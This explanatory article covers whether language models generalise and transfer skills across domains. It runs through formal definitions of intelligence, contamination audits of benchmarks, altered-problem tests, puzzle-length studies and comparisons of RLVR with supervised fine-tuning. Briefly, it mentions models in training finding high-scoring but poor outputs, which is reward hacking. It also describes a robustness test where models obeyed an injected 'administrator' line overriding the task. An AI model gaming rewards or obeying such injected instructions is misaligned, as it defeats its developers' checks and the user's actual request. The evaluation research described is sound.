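# Do language models transfer what they learn across domains, and are they generally intelligent?

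## What do generalisation, transfer and general intelligence mean?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. ChatGPT and Claude are language models that have been trained further, and people now use such systems to write software, prove theorems, read contracts and draft stories. Researchers disagree about how far the skills behind these uses depend on one another. If training on mathematics also makes a model better at law, researchers call this transfer from one domain to another. If it does not, the model may have a wide range of skills only because its training text covers a wide range of subjects. Whether models transfer what they learn bears on an older dispute about whether a machine can have general intelligence, and what would count as having it.

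### How a language model is made

The first stage of training is pretraining. A model contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Given the start of a passage, it computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to give the actual next token a higher probability, and repeats this across the whole body of text. GPT-2, an early model, was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

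A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training teaches it to answer requests. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect requests with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers by predicting them token by token. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model instead produces its own attempt, a program checks whether the result is correct, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name RLVR for this method, which uses a checking function in place of earlier methods' reward model, a second neural network that scores answers.

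*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a simple reward that added a score for a correct final answer to a score for following a required format. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, so that a simple rule could check it. The developers avoided neural reward models because a model in large-scale training tends to find outputs that score highly without being good. Developers now combine these methods. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an open recipe with about a million examples for imitation and about ten thousand prompts for RLVR, and adds that leading models of 2026 go through many rounds of training. RLVR needs a way to check answers, which exists for algebra and code but not for a legal opinion or a short story. Developers therefore have a practical reason to care whether gains in checkable subjects transfer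 to the others.

### From one system per task to one model for many

For most of the history of machine learning, developers built a separate system for each task, such as translation or question answering, and trained it on labelled examples of that task. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) called these systems "narrow experts" and suspected that training on single tasks in single domains was a major reason why they generalised so poorly. Their alternative was GPT-2, a model trained to predict web text. They reasoned that the web already contains incidental examples of many tasks, such as a sentence that mentions an English word and then gives the French for it, so a model that became good enough at predicting such text would have to begin doing the tasks.

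To some extent it did. GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, as measured by F1, which tracks overlap with the reference answers. That matched or beat three of four baseline systems, though GPT-2 had used none of the test's roughly 127,000 training examples. A year later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many weights. It scored 81.5 on the same test when given only an instruction, and 85.0 when the prompt also included worked examples.

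In-context learning means picking up a task from the text in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Brown and colleagues called this zero-shot, one-shot or few-shot, depending on whether the prompt held no worked examples, one, or as many as would fit (typically 10 to 100). They included tasks they thought unlikely to appear in the training text, such as using a new word in a sentence after a single definition. GPT-3 managed several of these, but did badly on some reading tests and on judging whether one statement follows from another. They also searched for contamination, meaning test items that appeared in the training data, and marked or left out the affected results.

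They left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one it met in training. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave a partial answer in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, for which they trained small models on artificial text. The models learned in context although they were not explicitly trained to do so, and the researchers suggest that a model does this by inferring a hidden concept shared by the examples in the prompt. That sounds closer to recognition than to learning from scratch, though a small artificial dataset cannot establish whether large models work the same way.

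### Generalisation and transfer

Suppose developers train a pretrained model further, using only algebra problems. Before and after, they give it three tests: algebra problems that were not in the training set, programming exercises, and questions about a contract. The scores below are invented.

| Test | Before | After | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| New algebra problems | 40 | 70 | In-domain gain |
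| Programming exercises | 50 | 56 | Positive transfer |
| Questions about a contract | 75 | 71 | Negative transfer |

Generalisation is good performance on cases that were not in the training data. The model generalises in algebra, since it solves 70 per cent of problems that were not in its training data. Transfer is a change in performance in one domain caused by learning in another, so measuring it requires comparing scores with and without that learning. The model learned to read contracts in pretraining, and the algebra training slightly reduced that ability. If the contract score had stayed at 75, transfer would have been zero. The last column of figures doesn't show the drop, so someone who saw only that column might wrongly conclude that the algebra training taught the model to read contracts.

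Near transfer is improvement on tasks that closely resemble the training tasks. For example, a model trained on algebra might improve at word problems, which it can solve with the same algebra once it has written down the equations. Far transfer is improvement on tasks that differ in both content and method, such as reading a contract. Programming lies somewhere in between, because the content is new but the habit of manipulating symbols step by step may still help. No sharp line separates near from far transfer, so researchers can choose a boundary that makes their results look better.

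Whether a subject is out-of-domain also depends on which training step you mean. Contracts are out-of-domain for the algebra training, but a model pretrained on the web has almost certainly been trained on some. GPT-2's results are ambiguous in the same way. Radford and colleagues did not train it specifically to translate, but they found naturally occurring translations between English and French in its training text.

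Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, grades generalisation by how unfamiliar the new cases are. A program that plays noughts and crosses by running through every possible game does not generalise, because it faces no uncertainty. Local generalisation means handling new cases from a familiar distribution, as when a classifier sorts unseen pictures of cats and dogs after training on many labelled ones. Broad generalisation means handling a whole category of tasks, including situations the system's makers could not foresee. His example is a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation means handling new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019, he attributed this ability only to humans and possibly other intelligent species.

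Chollet also takes the developer's experience into account, because a situation may be new to the system even though its developer anticipated it and built in the answer. He calls generalisation "developer-aware" when the situation is new to both the system and its developer. If the developers of the algebra model had added contract questions to its training because they knew the test was coming, a good result on contracts would not qualify, even if every test question was new to the model.

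### Legg and Hutter: success across all environments

The best-known mathematical definition of machine intelligence predates language models of this kind. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, distilled informal definitions by psychologists and computer scientists into one idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then wrote it as a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

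Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action based on everything that has happened so far. After each action, the environment $\mu$ returns an observation and a reward. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for correctly guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, but a capable agent would notice if the coins were biased and adjust its guesses.

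$V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, on a scale where the total never exceeds 1. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that respect this limit on reward. $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ weights each environment so that each extra bit of complexity halves its contribution. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. The sum $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

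The environments must be weighted unequally, because equal positive weights on infinitely many of them would have an infinite sum. Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that favours simple explanations will do well under these weights.

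The formula ranks simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because chess has a small weight and the machine can do nothing else. A crude learner ranks higher if it keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation and usually repeats that action.

The weights are also the part of the definition most open to criticism. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The length of a program also depends on the reference machine that runs it. Legg and Hutter concede that a different machine can change the ranking of agents, though they expect little effect on highly intelligent ones. No one can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no program can compute $K$ in general.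 Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

### Chollet: efficiency in gaining skills

Chollet argues that a high score may reflect a system's preparation more than the system itself, because developers can increase its skill by building in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of training data. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

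He therefore treats skill as the product of intelligence and looks for intelligence in the process that turns limited information into skill. In his model, a system practises on a task $T$ and produces a program, which then faces test situations. With the notation slightly simplified, his measure is:

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\operatorname{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

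$\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value the evaluator places on solving it. $C$ is a curriculum, one possible course of practice that brings the system to that level, and $p_C$ is its probability, so a system that reaches the level only some of the time loses credit.

$GD$, the generalisation difficulty, compares the shortest program that would have been perfect in practice with the shortest one that is good enough for the test. It is the share of the second program that someone would still have to supply, given the first program and everything in the system at the start. When the practice solution already passes the test, $GD$ is zero and the task adds nothing to the score, however good the performance. $P_T$, the priors, is the share of the solution that the system contained before practice began. $E_{T,C}$, the experience, is the relevant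 and new information that practice supplied. If two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, but one needed twice as much prior knowledge and experience combined, that one gets half the credit.

Chollet lets the evaluator choose the range of tasks to average over, openly rejecting the idea of universal intelligence. He argues that human intelligence is itself specialised. People easily find a route close to the shortest through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. He therefore proposes measuring machines over the range of tasks that humans can learn, and does not present his definition as the only valid one.

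### Where the two measures disagree

Legg and Hutter consider a machine that uses a gigantic table listing a good action for every situation in a vast range of environments. They accept that this machine is highly intelligent by their measure, however it works inside, because it succeeds so widely. On Chollet's formula, the same machine scores close to zero. Its solutions were built in from the start, so its priors are as high as they can be and nothing remains to generalise.

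Legg and Hutter disagree with Chollet less than it seems. They refuse to count efficiency as part of intelligence, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain is smaller. But that argument is about computing resources, while the denominator in Chollet's formula counts information. Legg and Hutter also point out that their own measure does test how quickly an agent learns from past data. The two accounts differ mainly on prior knowledge, which lowers a system's score under Chollet's formula but not under Legg and Hutter's.

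The two measures can treat a pretrained language model differently. If the model reads contracts well, that performance counts toward its score on Legg and Hutter's measure. Chollet's measure requires an estimate of how much contract law the model had already absorbed, which is very hard to make for a model trained on much of the web. Conversely, a system that learned one family of human puzzles from a handful of examples could score well on Chollet's measure over that scope but poorly on $\Upsilon$, because the puzzles would contribute very little to the total. Someone who only wants a contract read has little reason to prefer Chollet's measure, which is more informative when the system will face kinds of work that nobody prepared it for.

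Critics doubt that intelligence is only efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but not as a full definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially, while Chollet's may be so narrow that it measures aptitude for the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, the tests that grew out of his paper. The concern about narrowness applies more to the puzzles than to Chollet's formula, which allows any scope of tasks.

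### Breadth and level

The range of tasks a system can handle is distinct from how well it handles them. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. One model might be better at algebra than every mathematician but be unable to understand a contract, while another might perform like a mediocre student at algebra, programming and contracts.

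$\Upsilon$ doesn't capture this difference because it adds up performance over all environments, so an agent that does moderately well in many can get the same score as one that excels in fewer. Everyday use of the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) also blurs the difference. Musser observes that people have lately come to treat generality and superhuman ability as one idea, though the researchers who championed the term in the 1990s kept them separate. Breadth does not establish transfer either. If developers trained one model separately on algebra, programming and contracts, it could score well on all three even if none of the subjects had helped it learn another.

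## How can a test tell transfer from recall?

A language model that answers a question correctly may be reproducing an answer from training data that contained the exact question. It may also have learned a method that works only for that familiar kind of question, or something more general that also works on problems unlike those in its training data. A test score only counts correct answers, so it doesn't distinguish between these cases. The same problem arises with human examinees, but a large model's training data may include far more published exam papers than most people have read.

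Researchers try to tell transfer from recall by changing the test and checking whether the model still scores as well. They write fresh questions, alter the names and numbers in old ones, change the rules of a familiar task, or keep the rules and make the problem longer. In the ARC-AGI puzzles, the model has to work out the rule itself. Each of these changes also alters something else about the test, and most arguments about the results are over what else changed.

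### Contamination and how to detect it

If developers publish their training data, anyone can search it for test questions. The usual filters look for runs of words that a test question shares with a training document, which catches copies but misses paraphrases. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched for paraphrases in the whole post-training dataset of Olmo 3, a model with public training data. The search used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar content close together, to find training items that matched benchmark questions in content but not in wording.

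They also trained Olmo 3 and Qwen models on such paraphrases. Scores rose on other questions from the same benchmark that were not used in training, but not on related benchmarks. Training on items that only had similar embeddings gave no such gain. The models generalised in the ordinary sense, since the held-back questions were new to them. But anyone who measures generalisation only by holding back part of a benchmark would miss that the gain did not extend to related benchmarks.

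When a model's training data is secret, researchers need indirect evidence. They can check whether the model assigns an unusually high probability to the exact wording of a test, or they can try to make it recite test material. OpenAI took the second approach with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the repair, and its own repair counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. The original human repair and much discussion of it are public.

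In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 received the description, the human repair and the tests for each task. It then had 15 turns to extract those details from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. A language model acting as judge rated how much task-specific information each reply added. For the worst cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models could reproduce the human repair, or exact wording from the description, for some of the tasks. Given only a task's identification code, Gemini 3 Flash Preview produced details of the repair, including line numbers.

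A model could also earn points by recalling memorised details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, which involved repairing the Django software, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the bug report does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its working that this parameter may have appeared around Django 4.1 or 4.2.

Such tasks were nearly impossible because the benchmark was faulty. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently over 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these, or about 82 tasks, a sixth of the whole benchmark. Most often, the hidden tests required a detail that the report left out, such as the name of a function. Others checked for behaviour that nobody had requested. A competent programmer who had never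 seen the original repair would fail many of these tasks. The best scores had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, but OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training, and it stopped reporting the scores.

The probe shows that the models had seen some of the tasks before, but it can't show how much this raised their scores, because a model may be able to recite a fix that it could also have written without having seen it.

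OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because its probe had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, but it withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken too. The best models had reached 80.3 per cent on the public tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. A few of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete repair would pass. Such scores need this kind of checking before anyone asks whether they carry over to real work.

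### Fresh problems

The simplest way to rule out recall of particular answers is to write new questions. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had human writers produce 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The writers worked without any language model, and the researchers kept the new set, GSM1k, private.

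The comparison only works if the new problems are as hard as the old ones, so the researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. They also asked people to pick out the one new problem in a group of five. People succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 20 per cent. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems, compared with 4.1 old ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models trained only on older data, did about equally well on both sets.

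Some newer models scored up to 8 per cent lower on the fresh problems than on GSM8k, and the gaps were most consistent in the Phi and Mistral families. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger gaps (the squared rank correlation was 0.36), which suggests that they had partly memorised it. The leading models of the time showed little or no gap. Even a model with a gap could do more than recite, since Phi-2 scored 6 per cent lower on the fresh problems but still solved over half of them.

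Zhang and colleagues thought it more likely that a sufficiently strong model learns to do elementary arithmetic problems, even if its training data contains the test, than that the leading developers had filtered their data better. They doubted the filtering explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and a company was unlikely to clean the data for its largest model alone.

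That is good evidence against pure recall, but GSM1k resembles GSM8k very closely. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on paraphrases raises scores on unseen questions from the same benchmark, and it might also raise scores on questions written to look like that benchmark. A model could do well on GSM1k with a method that works for this style of problem and few others.

By June 2024 the best models scored over 95 per cent on GSM8k, which left little room to measure progress. Mathematics contests are harder and have new problems every year. A model can't have trained on questions from a contest held after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. *MathArena* (2025) tested over 50 models on 162 problems from seven contests held in 2025. It found substantial progress in mathematics and confirmed that contamination had affected scores on older tests.

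*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that people did better on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) than on the 2024 exam, but the models tested did worse. This may be because the 2024 problems were in the models' training data. A contest is fresh only for models with an earlier training cutoff, so researchers have to keep moving to new ones. Even a new problem may resemble an old one closely enough for a familiar method to solve it.

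### New names, new numbers and irrelevant details

Researchers can alter old problems instead of writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8k problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. The solution steps stay the same, so a model that has learned them should do about equally well on every version. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the centre of the scores on the altered ones. The drop was negligible for some models, including GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

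A second experiment added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday, then on Sunday picks double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, because the smaller ones still count. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five and answered 185. Clauses like this cut scores by up to 65 per cent, and even o1-preview, one of the strongest models in the study, declined significantly. Adding eight solved versions of the same problem, without the distracting clause, to the prompt helped some models but not others. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating steps from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

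Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, think the results for names and numbers can't support that conclusion. A model that finds one version of a problem hard will probably find the other 49 hard too, so the fifty versions aren't independent tests. When they retested 20 of the open models and allowed for this, only 8 showed a statistically significant change. The altered problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close. When the retest also accounted for number size, half of the remaining effects were no longer significant. In five of the eight models, the effect was also not significant under any of four other prompt formats.

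Much of the original drop may therefore have been noise or harder arithmetic. But the retest did not cover the irrelevant clauses, which had produced by far the largest drops.

Later models do better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) expanded the same 100 problems into 4,473 tests with paraphrases, typos, odd formatting, irrelevant context, padding and contradictory instructions, at up to five levels of severity. The stronger models among the four tested handled changes of wording and format well. Gemini 2.5 Flash also handled the added context, but GPT-4o-mini did not.

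All four models had two weaknesses. Each fell below 80 per cent of its normal accuracy when the prompt contained conflicting instructions, such as a line presented as coming from an administrator that overrides the task. This is weak evidence about mathematical ability, because a model that obeys the added line may still be able to solve the problem. The models also tended to compute an answer when a question rested on an impossible premise, instead of pointing out the flaw. This is more worrying, because someone who understood the question would be expected to notice it.

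*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 alterations to AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, and included more recent models. According to Golsefid, the alterations include ciphers and reversals. Scores fell by an average of 3 per cent for GPT-5.4, 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, and some open models fell to zero on certain alterations. A model has to decode ciphered or reversed text before it can start on the mathematics, so a large drop may reflect trouble with decoding.

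Changing the surface details of a problem can reveal that a model depends on particular wording. Passing such a test shows near transfer at most, because the method of solution stays the same.

### Changed rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) created what they called counterfactual tasks by keeping a task's general method but changing a condition that people normally take for granted. The simplest was two-digit addition in number bases other than ten.

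Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, and each place is worth nine times the one to its right. To add 27 and 62 in base 9, you start with the right-hand column, where 7 + 2 makes nine. Base 9 writes nine as 10, so you put down 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 plus the carried 1 makes nine again, so the answer is 100. In base 10, the same sum is 25 + 56 = 81, which is nine nines. Someone who adds out of base-10 habit will answer 89, which can't be right because base 9 has no digit 9. Getting 100 requires carrying at nine instead of ten, which a system can do if it understands carrying but not if it has only stored base-10 sums.

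The other tasks included running programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and finding chords on a guitar with altered tuning. A model might fail simply because it missed the instruction, so each task came with an easier check that the model had understood the new condition. In arithmetic, the model had to give the number that comes after a given one.

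GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did consistently worse under the changed rules, and in arithmetic some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks, so misunderstanding the rules can't explain most of its drop. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in the rarer bases 9 and 11. Adding up to 16 worked examples to the prompt narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

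Most scores under the new rules were still above chance, and the models that did best on the ordinary tasks tended to do best on the altered ones. Wu and colleagues therefore concluded that reasoning and reciting coexist in the models. They also acknowledged that the gaps they measured could overstate or understate how much the models rely on recall. Base-9 sums are a little harder because they have slightly more digits on average, but the web contains some base-9 arithmetic, so the gap might be wider for rules that were completely new to the models.

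Those models are now several generations old, but later tests of the same kind have found similar habits. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic, gives the model examples that follow the new rules, and counts how often it gives the answer that would be correct in ordinary arithmetic. In the base-9 example, those answers would be the 89s. This count separates errors of habit from other mistakes, which accuracy alone can't do. Less capable models kept reverting to ordinary arithmetic even after many examples, and the strongest models tested still did so to some degree.

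*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gave two small models, both trained by reinforcement learning, questions whose premises contradict known facts. The larger model, with about seven billion weights, scored 74.8 per cent on a comparison set and 41.2 per cent on these questions. The smaller model's accuracy dropped from 64.2 to 36.0 per cent. Models of this size are far less capable than the leading systems of 2026, so we can't tell from these results whether those systems still fall back on what they have memorised.

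### Longer versions of the same puzzle

In their main experiments, Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles that they could lengthen without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The same procedure works for any number of disks, so a model that has learned it should not need to have seen a puzzle of the same length before.

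"The Illusion of Thinking" tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. On all four puzzles, accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzle passed a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also began to write less working, though they were well under their length limit. Including the algorithm for solving the puzzle in the prompt made no real difference.

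The comparison between puzzles is the most relevant to recall. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, with near-perfect accuracy, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the model's training data may have included few examples.

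Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the design of the tests caused the collapse. This reply, written mostly by the model Claude Opus, estimated that each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens. At that rate, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 12 or 13 disks at most, and the study had used more. The study had also scored models as failing River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. Most attempts succeeded, but there were too few trials for a firm result.

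Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to remove the Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but the collapse remained. An eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's own estimate, far below the limit. Lawsen had suggested that models choose to stop early, but on eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, which doesn't look like a decision to save space. Standard solutions to the Tower of Hanoi probably appear in the training data, so models could have written the program from recall.

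A model may also know the procedure but slip while carrying it out. If it makes each move correctly 99 per cent of the time, and one error spoils the attempt, it will finish 31 moves about 73 per cent of the time and 255 moves only 8 per cent of the time. A steep fall in accuracy therefore needn't mean that the model lacks the general method. But at the same error rate, it would finish the 11 moves of River Crossing about 90 per cent of the time, so its failure there needs another explanation. Unfamiliarity is a reasonable one, though River Crossing also offers more choices at each step.

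Later tests avoided the disputed cases. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used only the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution, with no more than eight disks. The performance of Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 still collapsed at about seven or eight disks. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models on puzzles graded by difficulty. At the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, performance collapsed for every model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. On a puzzle about measuring out water by pouring it between jugs, all the models solved the first three levels perfectly, only Gemini 3 Pro solved the fourth, and none solved the fifth.

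## Does training in one domain improve a model in others?

Since 2025, several research groups have trained models in one domain, often mathematics, and compared their scores in other domains before and after the training. Reinforcement learning in one subject with checkable answers often raised scores in others, such as science and programming. The gains seldom extended to law, finance or medicine, and some training lowered scores in other domains. Part of the measured improvement came from models learning to give answers in the format a test expects, which is easy to mistake for better reasoning.

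### The same problems, two training methods

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with RLVR on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. Both methods started from Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with about 14 billion weights that had been pretrained but not post-trained.

For SFT, the researchers had a larger Qwen model write solutions, kept only those with a correct final answer, and trained the smaller model to imitate them. They did this twice, once with solutions from the larger model's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and once with solutions from its non-thinking mode.

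For RLVR, the model produced its own solutions, 16 for each problem. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$, its advantage is:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. GRPO therefore trains the model on text it already produces some of the time, whereas SFT trains it on another model's writing.

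Huan and colleagues then gave each model 12 tests in three groups. The "other reasoning" group covers programming, graduate-level science, planning and healthcare exams. The "non-reasoning" group covers answering questions about a passage, using common sense about time, following precise instructions and detecting false content. The table gives the average score in each group.

| Test group | Before training | SFT, thinking | SFT, non-thinking | RLVR |
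|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

These averages were recalculated from the individual scores because two of the printed averages for other reasoning, including 60.0 for RLVR, don't match the scores beside them.

Supervised fine-tuning on the thinking-mode solutions raised the model's mathematics score almost as much as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) did, but cut its non-reasoning score by more than half. RLVR raised all three averages.

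The gains in other reasoning depend heavily on ACPBench, a multiple-choice test of planning. The original model scored 10.7 on it, which is lower than guessing would normally earn, and all three trained models scored between 65 and 70. The original model's score probably understates its planning ability because some of its answers were unreadable. On the other three tests, RLVR raised the average from 36.6 to 46.2, while both SFT models stayed within a point of the original. So RLVR on mathematics improved other kinds of reasoning, while SFT on the same problems had little effect.

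### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues summarise such results in a Transferability Index. They first calculate the relative gain on each benchmark $b$, and then average the gains over a group $g$:

$$\Delta R_g = \operatorname{Avg}_{b \in g} \left[ \frac{R_b^{\text{after}} - R_b^{\text{before}}}{R_b^{\text{before}}} \right] \qquad \text{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

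The index is positive if scores in the group rose along with mathematics scores, and negative if they fell. Here is the calculation for the RLVR model on non-reasoning tasks.

| Group | Test | Before | After | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 3.285 |
| | AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 3.086 |
| | MATH500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 0.454 |
| | OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | 0.211 |
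| | **Mean** | | | **1.759** |
| Non-reasoning | CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.820 |
| | MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | 0.093 |
| | IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 0.012 |
| | HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | 0.140 |
| | **Mean** | | | **0.516** |

The paper's index of 29.3 is the mean relative gain, 0.516, divided by 1.759 and multiplied by 100. But CoQA alone accounts for 88 per cent of that mean gain. The original model scored only 10 on CoQA, so an increase of 18 points counts as a gain of 182 per cent. Without CoQA, the mean gain falls to 0.082 and the index to about 4.6.

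The low starting score is also suspicious because GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 55 on the same test, though on a more lenient measure. The stronger model's score of 10 is more likely to come from answering in the wrong form than from misreading the passages.

Dividing by the gain in mathematics distorts the index in a second way, so the raw scores are a better guide. On non-reasoning tasks, the non-thinking SFT model ended with a higher average than the thinking one (29.0 against 21.1), but its index is far worse (−250.2 against −41.2). It had improved much less in mathematics, so its drop in score is divided by a smaller number. For the same reason, its index for other reasoning tasks is about nine times that of the RLVR model, although the RLVR model scored higher on them.

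The researchers also calculated the index for models that other developers had released. For non-reasoning tasks, it was negative for all nine SFT models and positive for five of the six RLVR models. The exception was DAPO-Qwen-32B, at −6.8. However, seven of the nine SFT models had started from models that could already follow instructions, so they had more non-reasoning ability to lose than the RLVR models, which had all started from base models that had only been through pretraining. Two versions of General-Reasoner allow a fairer comparison, because both started from Qwen3-14B-Base and learned from the same broader collection of problems. The index was −56.6 for the SFT version and +38.9 for the RLVR version.

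### Does drift explain the forgetting?

Huan and colleagues argue that SFT makes a model forget because it pushes the model far from its original behaviour, even on requests unrelated to mathematics. To test this, they compared the probabilities that the original and trained models assign to each token, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models make identical predictions. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the divergence was 0.283 for the non-thinking SFT model and 0.019 for the RLVR model.

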